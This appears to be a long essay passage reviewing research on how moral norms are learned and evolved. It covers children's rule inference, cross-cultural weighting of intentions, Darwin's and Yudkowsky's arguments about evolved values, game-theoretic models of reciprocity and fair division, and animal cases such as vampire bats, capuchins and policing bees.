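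Nichols and his colleagues found that, in transcripts of adults talking to young children, nearly all the corrections concerned things the child had done. They also taught adults made-up rules by example. Participants whose examples showed only people causing an outcome inferred a narrow rule, while those who also saw someone get in trouble for leaving things as they were inferred a broad one.

A single example led most participants to favour the narrow rule. This effect is stronger than the theory predicts, since one example should only double the odds. An innate bias could explain this, but Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols proposed in 2017 that people expect a new rule to be about actions because they have already met so many rules of that type. In their experiments, participants who had just learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to read a new rule that way too. The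 bias therefore responds to experience, though experiments on adults can't show whether infants start with one.

This work is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to pass morality on, because the calculation is the same whatever the learner wants. But the learner must be able to consider both rules, which requires telling causing from allowing. Inferring a rule also gives the learner no reason to follow it.

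### Do people inherit the ability to follow norms from their culture?

Most sceptics do not dispute the cautious kind of nativism, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes does. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) she argues that children acquire from other people even their ability to think about norms. She had earlier compared such abilities to reading, a specialised skill that people learn from their culture.

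Heyes divides the psychology of norms into two parts. The first consists of automatic processes, such as learning from reward and punishment, which are innate, shared with many other animals and not specific to norms. The second is explicit thinking about what one ought to do. Children build it from reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through years of conversation and correction. On this view, adults who tell a child off are teaching her the rule and also helping her develop the ability to think about rules.

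Children take to norms early and with surprising enthusiasm. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught three-year-olds an invented game, and many of them objected when a puppet played it differently, although the mistake harmed nobody. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight very different societies. In all eight, children corrected a partner who seemed to be breaking the rules. By contrast, few children learn to read without lessons, and plenty of societies have managed without reading.

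Heyes can answer that every society corrects its children, so by the age of three they have had thousands of lessons in norms. The eight societies also differed in how often and how children stepped in. A decisive test would need children who had grown up without correction, and raising them that way would be unethical. Children's early and universal enthusiasm for stepping in fits an innate readiness somewhat better, but it falls well short of refuting her.

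If Heyes is right, a learner with no inherited norm psychology could still acquire one if someone made the effort to instil it. But she does not think every learner could do so. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she accepts that genes have made humans unusually tolerant of each other's company and given babies a strong interest in faces and voices. These traits keep a child close to her teachers for years and make her value their approval. A learner who did not care about approval would need another reason to pay attention.

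### How much do intentions matter?

People in Los Angeles blame a man much less for taking a stranger's bag by mistake than for stealing it. Mikhail's moral grammar relies on such distinctions, and many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere make them in much the same way. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small communities that live by foraging, herding or gardening. Participants heard about someone who took another person's property, struck somebody, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, deliberately or by accident.

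People in all ten societies gave intentions some weight, but the amount varied widely and was greatest in the two Western samples, from Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, intentions made little difference overall. The pattern also depended on the offence and the excuse. Acting in self-defence reduced blame nearly everywhere, while some other excuses that Western courts accept, such as insanity, reduced it much less in some places.

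Yasawan custom discourages speculation about what other people are thinking, which might explain the result. Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) returned to the island and found that people judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first got them to think about thoughts, the islanders judged the failed attempts more harshly. They were able to take intentions into account, but their culture had taught them not to dwell on them.

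This is hard to reconcile with any theory that builds a fixed weight for intentions into an innate grammar, although a grammar with adjustable settings could allow for it. It fits Nichols's account better, since children in each place hear different examples. Ayars and Nichols also found that adults who had studied laws punishing accidents were more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents.

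As far as anyone knows, babies in Yasawa and Los Angeles have the same innate drives, but they grow up to weigh intentions differently. Human drives alone therefore do not determine this part of morality, and a learner with other drives would not be at a special disadvantage in learning it. It would need what a child needs, which is to understand what an intention is and to see enough local examples of who gets blamed.

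## Could human values easily have been different?

If human babies everywhere inherit much the same drives, different ancestors might have given them different drives, and so different values. Charles Darwin argued this using honeybees as an example.

### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin imagined people living under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill daughters that could become queens. Darwin thought natural selection had favoured these killings because they served the community.

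He added that the bee would still gain "some feeling of right or wrong, or a conscience". In his view, any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. Social instincts are always present, while desires such as hunger pass quickly and leave only a faint memory. A creature that abandons a companion in order to eat will later remember the companion vividly and the hunger hardly at all, and will wish it had acted differently. Once the species has language, public opinion adds to the pressure.

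This could happen whatever the social instincts were. An intelligent worker bee might feel guilty for sparing a brother. Darwin compared morality to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things. He therefore thought that an intelligent social animal would almost inevitably have a conscience, but that what it felt was right or wrong would depend on its species.

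Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that the example is ambiguous, because Darwin does not say whether his imaginary people differ from us only in their surroundings or also in their inherited nature. A human baby brought up in something like a hive would still have human drives, so only a change in inherited nature is relevant to whether evolution could have given us different values. Darwin probably meant such a change, since he told one critic that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

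The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had limited their populations by killing baby girls. His reply shows that intelligence does not guarantee mildness, but Sidgwick could still say that many people have since come to condemn infanticide, and that clever bees might too.

### Termites, aliens and John Foster Dulles

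In *Comparative Social Theory*, one of the Tanner Lectures, the ant biologist Edward O. Wilson (1979) told a similar story as a joke. He imagined a speech by a scholarly termite whose ancestors had grown to ten kilograms and learned to write in scent. The termite lists moral principles that it considers "mostly self-evident and universal", including the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system and the evil of workers having offspring. If every member of a species inherits the same dispositions, a principle can seem self-evident to all of them and still be peculiar to that species.

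Wilson later made the argument in earnest with the philosopher Michael Ruse, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson, 1986). They hold that people learn under the influence of "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in development that make some choices much more likely than others. They cite the Dani people of New Guinea, who had very few words for colours. Volunteers learned new colour terms about twice as fast when the terms matched the four basic colours named in other languages. Ruse and Wilson think similar biases shape morality, and their main example is the avoidance of sibling incest. They expect moral principles to differ between intelligent species because the biases come from a species' genetic history. They can easily imagine aliens who approve of cannibalism, incest, killing one's parents and eating each other's faeces.

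Real animals do some or all of these things, which shows that selection can favour the behaviour. But none of them has a moral code, so nobody knows whether a species could behave like that and also develop language, laws and ethics. Being able to imagine such a species is weak evidence that it could evolve, since people can imagine many creatures that could never evolve. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, argues that a radically different evolved morality is impossible. The evidence about incest is also weaker than Ruse and Wilson supposed, because they relied partly on the kibbutz marriages.

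In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Ruse (2009) offers a less exotic alternative. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for much of the 1950s, hated the Russians, thought this was his moral duty, and knew that they hated him. Ruse says this mutual hatred kept a kind of peace. Humans might have evolved to believe that their highest duty was to hate their neighbours, while leaving them unharmed for fear of retaliation. According to Ruse, such a morality could have the same formal structure as ours but different content.

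Fear of retaliation can stop neighbours from attacking each other, but it doesn't give them a reason to nurse a sick neighbour or feed his children. So the Dulles morality would suit creatures that need little from one another better than it would suit hunter-gatherers who share food.

### One criterion, many rewards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues from how natural selection works. Its only criterion is inclusive fitness, so one might expect it to produce creatures that care about nothing else. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he writes that such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of having descendants. They would not even need an appetite, since a creature that wants descendants and knows that starving animals have none would eat anyway.

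Yudkowsky thinks such a creature never evolved because reasoning came so late. For most of animal history, no brain could work out that sugar eaten in autumn turns into fat, which helps an animal survive the winter and mate in spring. Genes that made sugar taste good led animals to eat it without understanding any of this. A useful reward had to come soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it, and the behaviour had to lead to more offspring in the long run. Many rewards met both conditions, including those for building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

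When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. Adding planning to these existing rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them all with one desire for descendants. That would have required rebuilding the whole reward system, as well as a concept of inclusive fitness that nobody had until the twentieth century.

The rewards remained when circumstances changed. Confectionery has weakened the link between sweetness and good nutrition, and contraception has weakened the link between sex and children, but people still enjoy sweet food and sex. Yudkowsky describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire". Moral feelings can outlast their original function in the same way. A couple who adopt an unrelated baby may love her as much as any parents love a child, although this does nothing to spread their genes.

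Selection for reproduction does not by itself determine what a creature wants. Humans and dung flies both evolved under it, yet they react to dung in opposite ways. But what a creature finds rewarding is not arbitrary, because it had to promote reproduction in that creature's way of life. Two species of fruit-eating primate, for example, would probably both like sugar. How much another intelligent species' values could differ from ours therefore depends largely on how many ways of life could produce an intelligent species.

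### Why humans are so alike

Even if values depend on evolutionary history, human groups need not have evolved very different moral natures. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why complex mental machinery should be nearly the same in everyone. A complex adaptation needs many genes that work together. Suppose gene B is useful only to individuals who also have gene A. Selection will hardly favour B until A is common. Once nearly everyone has A, B can spread, followed by a gene C that depends on both. The machinery builds up in small steps, each almost universal before the next begins.

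Now suppose instead that an adaptation needs six genes, all useless without the others, and that each is present in 10 per cent of the population. If the genes occur independently, the chance that an individual has all six is

0.1⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000

A population of 10,000 would contain a complete set about once in a hundred generations. The table shows how the odds change as the genes become more common. The last column matters most for selection, because a gene benefits its carrier only if the other five are also present.

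| Frequency of each gene | Chance of having all six | Chance that a carrier of one has the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32 |
| 90% | 53% | 59% |
| 99% | 94% | 95% |

If the complete adaptation gave its owner 10 per cent more offspring, each gene at a frequency of 10 per cent would gain an average advantage of one in a million. In a small population, chance would affect the gene's frequency more than an advantage that small.

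Sexual reproduction also breaks up the rare complete sets, which a creature that reproduced by copying itself would pass on whole. Suppose a child gets each gene from one parent or the other with equal probability, and that one parent has all six genes while the other is a typical member of the population. The child then has a 55 per cent chance of getting any particular gene, and a chance of 0.55⁶, or about 1 in 36, of getting all six.

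Yudkowsky allows one exception, for sex differences. Neither sex can drive the other to extinction, so selection can maintain two designs where it favours different traits in males and females.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One reader pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20 per cent of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm without it. B then has a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough. This is a fair correction for two genes, but it helps much less with six, because a gene that needs five others, each at 20 per cent, has only 1/3,125 of its full advantage.

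A more serious objection is that selection sometimes favours a variant only while it is rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Suppose exploiting others works well when nearly everyone is trusting, but less well as exploiters multiply and people become wary. A population could then permanently contain both exploiters and non-exploiters. One reader mentioned a cuttlefish, *Sepia apama*, in which some males disguise themselves as females.

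Every member of a species can carry the genes for both forms of a stable variant like these, with a simple switch that determines which one develops, so the variants do not require two separate sets of complex machinery. Men, for example, carry most of the genes needed to build a uterus. An exploiter might likewise have the ordinary human machinery for guilt with one component turned down. The argument therefore still holds for complex machinery, but it does not show that everyone has the same character.

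Another reader noted that even if everybody can feel pity, some people feel a great deal and others hardly any. Moral and political values are heritable, which suggests that genes contribute to such differences. Selection can also act on this variation. Humans might have become somewhat harsher or more obedient just through changes in the strength of existing feelings, but losing the capacity for pity altogether would have required different mental mechanisms.

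None of this implies that other species would be like humans. Genes mix only within a species, so once two populations stop interbreeding, a gene can become universal in one and never appear in the other. Later genes then come to depend on it, which makes it hard to remove. This is why nearly all birds have wings and no humans do. Yudkowsky cites evidence that people in every known culture make promises and become sexually jealous, but because all these people are related, the traits they share are poor evidence that an unrelated intelligent species would do the same.

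### How far back would history have to change?

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, thinks that if morality had evolved in a distantly related species with a very different social life, its moral beliefs would have been correspondingly different. He calls this "phyletic contingency", from the biologists' word for a branch of the tree of life. He thinks human morality resembles the whale's tail in this way. Whales swim by beating horizontal tails up and down, while fish beat vertical tails from side to side. The horizontal tail is no better for life in the sea, and whales have it because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down.

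Mogensen expects "brute disagreement", in which two species give opposite answers to the same moral question although they agree on the other facts and reason equally well. Differences in subject matter would not be enough. Intelligent bees might have elaborate rules about the temperature of the hive, but these would not conflict with anything humans believe. Moral feelings, however, extend beyond the conditions in which they were useful. People condemn sibling incest even when contraception rules out children, so a species without that aversion could disagree with them about the same act.

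His evidence comes partly from other primates. He argues that humans share emotional biases with chimpanzees and bonobos, inherited from a common ancestor, and that many moral rules restrain a tendency to seek dominance. Squirrel monkeys show little dominance within their groups, so they would have less need for such rules.

He also cites disagreements between human cultures. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi of Arizona were more tolerant of cruelty to animals than other Americans, although they were more likely to see animals as similar to people. Young men on horseback competed to pull a buried chicken from the ground and then fought over the pieces. One man who enjoyed the game told Brandt that animals feel as much pain as humans. In another study, by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser, rural Maya in Mexico judged harmful acts no worse than harmful omissions,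 while Maya living in towns distinguished between them.

These cases show that people can disagree about values without disagreeing about the facts. But rural and urban Maya have much the same evolutionary history, so the difference between them presumably comes from how they live. This difference is therefore better evidence that morality varies with social organisation than that it varies with ancestry. It even suggests that some differences between species might disappear if the species came to live in similar ways.

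Any claim about the morality of a species that never existed is a prediction about evolution, and Mogensen admits that such predictions are speculative, though they are safest for close relatives of humans. Ruse and Wilson put the split between the human line and the other great apes at six or seven million years ago. Mogensen's evidence suggests that if another ape lineage had produced the first civilisation, its members would share many of our emotional reactions. The most likely differences would be in traits that probably appeared after the split, such as human fathers providing for their children.

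On a more distant branch of the animal kingdom, much older features could differ, including who reproduces and whether parents know their young. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Mogensen quotes, expects that a species organised like ants or termites would find human ideas of individuality and privacy curious at best. Life elsewhere in the universe presumably would not share even the common ancestor of all life on Earth. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought evolutionary theory gave good reason to doubt that anything like the human body would appear elsewhere, but no similar reason to doubt that intelligence might. Without shared ancestry to reason from, predictions about the values of such life can rest only on general arguments about what any intelligent social species would need.

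### Which values depend most on human biology?

The values in the table have plausible links to particular features of human biology, but the evidence varies a great deal.

| Value | Biological feature | Evidence for the link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for children | Children depend on adults for years | Selection favours helping close relatives | Many other animals care for their young |
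| Sexual fidelity | Lasting pair bonds | Sexual jealousy is reported in every known culture | The reports do not compare humans with species that lack pair bonds |
| Avoiding sibling incest | Inbreeding harms children | Childhood cues predict adult aversion | Evidence about moral condemnation is thin |
| Limits on domination | Apes compete for rank | Squirrel monkeys show little dominance, as Mogensen notes | Monkeys have no moral rules to compare |
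| Freedom to have children | Most adults can reproduce | Most honeybees and termites never do | Nobody knows what an intelligent insect would value |
| Respect for possessions | People use food and territory that others could take | Many animals respect prior possession | The tendency is too widespread to be peculiarly human |
| Avoiding filth | Faeces carry disease | Dung repels people and attracts dung flies | Toddlers are happy to touch faeces |

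Caring for children may be the most important of these. Darwin thought that the pleasure animals take in company probably grew out of affection between parents and offspring, because social instincts seem to develop where the young stay with their parents for a long time. If so, a species whose young looked after themselves from birth might never develop sympathy. But a species that learns most of what it knows probably needs a long childhood, during which someone has to care for the young. Octopuses are a partial exception. They learn well and grow up without their parents, but they don't pass knowledge on to the next generation.

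Pair bonds look less necessary. Rick Searle takes the philosopher Erik Wielenberg to imply that perceiving moral truth requires an evolutionary history of pair bonds and shared child care. If so, Searle argues in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, humans may be the only species in the universe that can do it. He anticipates the reply that intelligent aliens would also need a long period of learning. That is a better reason to expect shared child care than pair bonds, because a mother could get help from her relatives or the whole group instead of a mate. An intelligent species could therefore love its children as much as humans do and see nothing wrong with infidelity.

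## Would other social species arrive at the same morality?

Separate lineages can evolve similar traits because they face similar problems, a process biologists call convergence. Whales and fish both have smooth, tapering bodies, which reduce drag in water, and octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. Morality might converge too. Animals that live together have to settle who eats what, whom to help and how to treat those who take without giving. If only a few arrangements work, species with very different histories might all come to return favours, share resources and respect possessions.

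Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. It is a natural way to look for such arrangements because it needs no assumptions about a species' body or feelings.

### When does it pay to return a favour?

Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and at each meeting either can give up *c* to provide the other with a larger benefit, *b*. In a single meeting, an animal always does better by not helping. Over many meetings, an animal that refuses may lose the other's help. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* sets out the usual model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a simple strategy called tit-for-tat. An animal that follows this strategy, a reciprocator, helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever its partner did last time.

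Let *w* be the chance that one meeting will lead to another, so that the average number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*). Two reciprocators always help each other, and each earns *b* − *c* per meeting. An animal that never helps gets *b* from a reciprocator once and nothing after that. Among reciprocators, it therefore does no better than they do if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

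*w* ≥ *c*/*b*

If help costs 1 and is worth 3, reciprocity can hold its own once the chance of another meeting reaches one third.

| Chance of another meeting | Average number of meetings | Reciprocator earns | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

A similar rule covers favours to strangers. If animals help only those with a good reputation, helping can survive when the chance of knowing another's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*. The model also favours something like forgiveness, because reciprocators who sometimes overlook a failure to help do better than strict ones. When one of two strict reciprocators fails to help by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and this can go on indefinitely.

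But constant defection is also stable. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 at its first meeting with each of them and gets nothing back. A few reciprocators can still get started if they deal with each other often enough. In the last row of the table, it would be enough for one in every 20 of their partners to be a reciprocator, since they gain 20 from each of those partnerships and lose 1 from each of the others.

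### Dividing a cake

Fair shares are a separate problem from returned favours. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms imagines two people who find a cake that neither has a special right to. Each writes down the share she wants. If the two claims add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets any. Nearly everyone asks for half, but self-interest doesn't explain why. If I know you will claim two thirds, the best I can do is claim one third, and the same reasoning supports any other pair of claims that add up to the whole cake.

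Skyrms answers by letting the claims evolve. Individuals from a large population meet at random, and claims that win more cake become more common through inheritance or imitation. If everyone claims 60 per cent, nobody gets anything, and if everyone claims 30 per cent, some cake is left over that a newcomer could win by claiming more. One half is the only claim that can be stable when everyone makes it.

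A mixture of claims can also be stable. Suppose half the population claims one third of a cake and the other half claims two thirds. Both types average a third. A newcomer who claims half will meet someone claiming two thirds half the time and get nothing, so she averages a quarter. The population stays as it is, although everyone would do better if all claimed half.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, estimated how often a population would fall into such a trap. They used ten dimes instead of a cake and ran the model from 100,000 random starting points. In 62,209 runs, everyone ended up claiming half. Most of the others ended with some individuals claiming four dimes and the rest six. In other versions of the model, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to the equal split.

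The figure rose above 99.5 per cent when 10,000 individuals on a grid bargained only with their neighbours and copied the most successful one. Fair bargainers in a cluster do well with each other, and the individuals next to them start to copy them. Random meetings can have a similar effect if individuals meet their own type slightly more often than they would by chance. In an example from Skyrms's *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, the modest and greedy types still average a third of a cake once their proportions settle. A fair newcomer meets another fair bargainer one time in five, which raises her average to 0.35, so fairness spreads.

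But people also choose their partners. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, point out that greedy bargainers would seek out modest ones, which should help the unequal mixture survive. They also doubt that human ancestors often had to make simultaneous claims and lost everything if the claims added up to too much. Not everyone thinks justice requires equal shares when one person needs the food more or did more to get it. The 62 per cent figure treats every starting point as equally likely, but nobody knows where real populations started, so it is not the probability that a real species would become fair.

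### Stable does not mean fair

According to what game theorists call the folk theorem, almost any pattern of behaviour in a repeated game can be stable if it leaves everyone better off than no cooperation would and the players are likely enough to meet again. Suppose Ann helps Bob at every meeting, Bob helps Ann only at every second one, and each will stop for good if the other breaks the pattern. With the same costs and benefits as before, Ann gains 0.5 per meeting on average and Bob gains 2.5. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern if the chance of another meeting is at least about 77 per cent.

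Punishment further widens the range of possible norms. In "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that almost any rule can persist if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Game theory therefore gives good reason to expect that another intelligent social species would have norms, but much less reason to expect any particular ones.

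Fairness is also more fragile once a population contains recognisable groups. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) reviews bargaining models in which everyone carries a visible but meaningless label, such as green or yellow, and can treat the two groups differently. Members of each group may deal fairly with one another while all the greens demand 70 per cent from yellows. A yellow who demands half from a green gets nothing, so she has no reason to try. The groups start out identical except for their labels, and neither has power over the other. In an early model by Robert Axtell and colleagues, the groups most often reached equality, but regularly ended up in an unequal arrangement instead.

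Being in a minority can worsen a group's bargaining position. Its members deal with the larger group more often than the larger group's members deal with them, so they learn sooner to make demands the larger group will accept, which may mean settling for less. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* tested this with 112 people who bargained repeatedly in groups of unequal size, and the minority did end up with less.

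These models assume that each side has something the other wants. Reciprocity gives no reason to help those who can never help in return, or strangers one will not meet again. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them. He thought compassion would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not. A species could be fair to its own members and ruthless to everyone else without contradicting any result in this part of game theory.

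### Morality as cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, define morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They use game theory and biology to identify seven types of cooperative behaviour, and predict that every culture will regard all seven as good. Their prediction allows for some variety, because cultures may rank the seven differently.

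The study tested this with ethnographies, the detailed descriptions that anthropologists write of the societies they live among. The researchers chose 60 societies from an archive that covers hundreds and collected 3,460 paragraphs about their ethics and norms. In 962 cases, a paragraph showed a moral attitude to one of the seven behaviours, and the attitude was favourable in 961. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. The table gives the number of societies in which the researchers found each behaviour treated as good.

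| Problem | Behaviour | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Helping family | 47 |
| Acting together for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 44 |
| Exchange that others could exploit | Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Conflict settled by a show of strength | Bravery | 32 |
| Conflict settled by giving way | Respect for superiors | 35 |
| A disputed resource that can be divided | Fair division | 9 |
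| A disputed resource that someone already holds | Respect for property | 54 |

Fair division did badly partly because of how the researchers defined it. They counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, while an independent coder who did not know the hypothesis also counted ordinary sharing. The two sets of judgments agreed poorly until the coders discussed their differences. Agreement on the other six behaviours ranged from moderate to good.

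The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval of them, and an author who never mentioned a value could not count against it. Under the theory, people may also condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. This can explain away many apparent exceptions, including the Chuuk thief.

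The coding rules also contain little about outsiders. They list not stealing "from your group at least" under property, and going to war to defend the group under group loyalty. A society could therefore plunder its neighbours and still satisfy all seven predictions.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people moralise much besides cooperation. They care how others treat the dead, and they are outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig, but not because he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also asks why people regard cooperation as a duty rather than as something nice, like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't be enough to produce morality.

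Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Oliver Scott Curry extended the survey in *Moral universals* (2024). They listed words associated with each of the seven values and used a computer to count them in descriptions of 196 more societies, bringing the total to 256. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences by region and by how people got food. The results for the original 60 societies matched the earlier coding well enough for the researchers to trust the method. But a word count is better at detecting what a text discusses than what the people in it approve of, and the texts come from the same archive as before.

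Neighbouring peoples borrow from each other, so the 60 societies Curry and colleagues studied are not independent tests. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. The researchers chose a sample that reduces it but does not remove it. Since all humans are related, no sample of human societies can show whether people everywhere respect property because they found the same solution independently or because they inherited the same disposition. To tell these apart, researchers need lineages whose social lives evolved separately.

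### Bats that share blood

Vampire bats can starve after two or three nights without blood. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson (2013) kept 20 captive bats away from food, one at a time, on 48 days over two years, and recorded which of the others fed them. How much one bat gave another depended far more on how much it had received from that bat than on whether they were related. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 per cent were not relatives.

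The bats fit the simple model well. They live for many years in stable groups, so they are likely to meet again, and a small amount of blood is worth much more to a starving bat than to a full one. They probably don't keep strict accounts of favors. When Carter and colleagues (2020) put unfamiliar bats together, the bats groomed each other first, and some later began to share food, which looks more like building a friendship than like tit-for-tat. Most mammals don't share food this way, so bats and humans probably did not inherit the behavior from a common ancestor. This is a plausible case of convergence on reciprocity, though nobody has shown that bats disapprove when one bat lets another down.

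### Do monkeys object to unequal pay?

A sense of fairness would be closer to human morality. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) taught brown capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for food. When both monkeys in a pair were offered cucumber, they nearly always traded. When one monkey saw her partner receive a grape, which capuchins much prefer, she often refused to hand over the token or to take the cucumber. She refused most often when the partner got the grape without trading for it.

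The monkey may have been protesting about unfairness, or she may just have wanted a grape after seeing one. Brosnan and de Waal tried to rule out the second explanation by putting grapes where a partner would have been. Refusals were also common then, but they fell over the session, whereas they rose when a partner got the grapes. Later experiments with capuchins, chimpanzees, dogs and other animals gave conflicting results.

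Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 23 experiments of this type, with more than 60,000 observations of 18 species. They found no evidence that animals refused food because a partner had received something better. Some animals may still care about inequality, since refusing food is only one way to show it and a hungry monkey has a strong reason to accept. But the capuchin experiments are no longer good evidence for a sense of fairness in other species.

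A 2017 experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues suggests another explanation for such refusals. Chimpanzees rejected poor food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did, whether or not another chimpanzee was there. They seem to have been disappointed in the person, who could have given them something better. That reaction is still social, but it does not involve comparing their share with another's.

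### Police in the beehive

Insects are a better test of convergence, because their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had no society. Their colonies contain a good deal of conflict. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. By Hamilton's rule, a worker should favour her own sons (relatedness one half) over the queen's (one quarter). But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a half-sister's son is related to a worker by only one eighth. Each worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself and by preventing the others from doing so.

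Honeybee workers police each other. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that they remove nearly all worker-laid eggs within a day, while sparing many more of the queen's. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay in species where policing destroyed a larger share of the workers' eggs. Much of the workers' apparent selflessness is therefore a response to enforcement. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, many more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, and the workers kill most of the surplus.

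Insects and humans have thus arrived separately at ways of suppressing selfish behaviour that would damage the group, but the behaviour they enforce is very different. Bee policing stops most females from having offspring, which most humans would consider a gross violation of their freedom. There is also no sign that a worker who eats an egg thinks the bee that laid it did wrong. In *Social norms and superorganisms* (2023), the philosopher Powell suggests defining social norms by what they do for a group rather than by the thoughts of its members, so that insect policing could count. Someone who thinks morality requires guilt or blame will find this definition much too broad.

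### Powell and Buchanan on contingency

Powell's earlier book, *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), examines Stephen Jay Gould's claim that if evolution started again, it would produce very different animals. Powell partly defends this claim, arguing that basic body plans, such as that of vertebrates, may owe a great deal to accident. But brains and image-forming eyes, which let an animal perceive objects and act on them, evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and the group of molluscs that includes octopuses. This suggests that complex minds are more likely to evolve repeatedly than particular bodies are. It does not show that morality would evolve repeatedly too, since complex minds can evolve in animals that live alone, as most octopuses do.

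In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Powell and the philosopher Allen Buchanan also argue that evolution gave humans a moral capacity that responds to circumstances, rather than one fixed morality. Where people face disease, raids and scarce food, they tend to develop moralities that favour their own group and treat outsiders as threats. In safer and richer societies, more people can come to care about foreigners and even animals. Buchanan and Powell point to the abolition of slavery and the growth of concern for animals, which are hard to explain as strategies for spreading one's genes or getting favours back.

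If they are right, another species could also evolve to cooperate but might or might not come to care about outsiders. A species with a similarly flexible capacity might come to care about them once it was safe and prosperous, but one whose loyalties were fixed at birth might not, however peaceful its surroundings became.

### Intelligent life elsewhere

Evidence from Earth can take this question no further, and arguments about aliens are mostly thought experiments. In a 2014 exchange published by Cato Unbound, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow tried to infer the character of aliens from how they had evolved. For instance, a species that had long competed with an intelligent rival might be automatically hostile to any other intelligent species. A species that did not know which children belonged to which parents would have no inherited wealth or rank.

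The economist Robin Hanson replied that this reasoning might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of us, but any we met would more likely be millions of years ahead. By then, selection would have fitted them to their current conditions and largely erased the effects of their origins. Since physics is the same everywhere, he expects very old civilisations to converge on whatever helps them survive and compete. He predicts patient creatures that are selfish about their own reproduction, and friendly or hostile to strangers depending on which benefits them more. A civilisation that took complete control of its own evolution early on could be an exception and keep its original character.

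*Alien Axiology*, an essay on a discussion forum, is more hopeful. It argues that any species intelligent enough to understand its position will refuse to exploit weaker ones, because a still stronger species could turn up and do the same to it. This assumes that the stronger species would treat others according to how they had treated those weaker than themselves. If it simply took what it wanted, nobody would have a reason for restraint. A species also wouldn't hold back if it thought nobody stronger was likely to find out. The essay's biology is unreliable too, since it expects most intelligent aliens to look roughly human.

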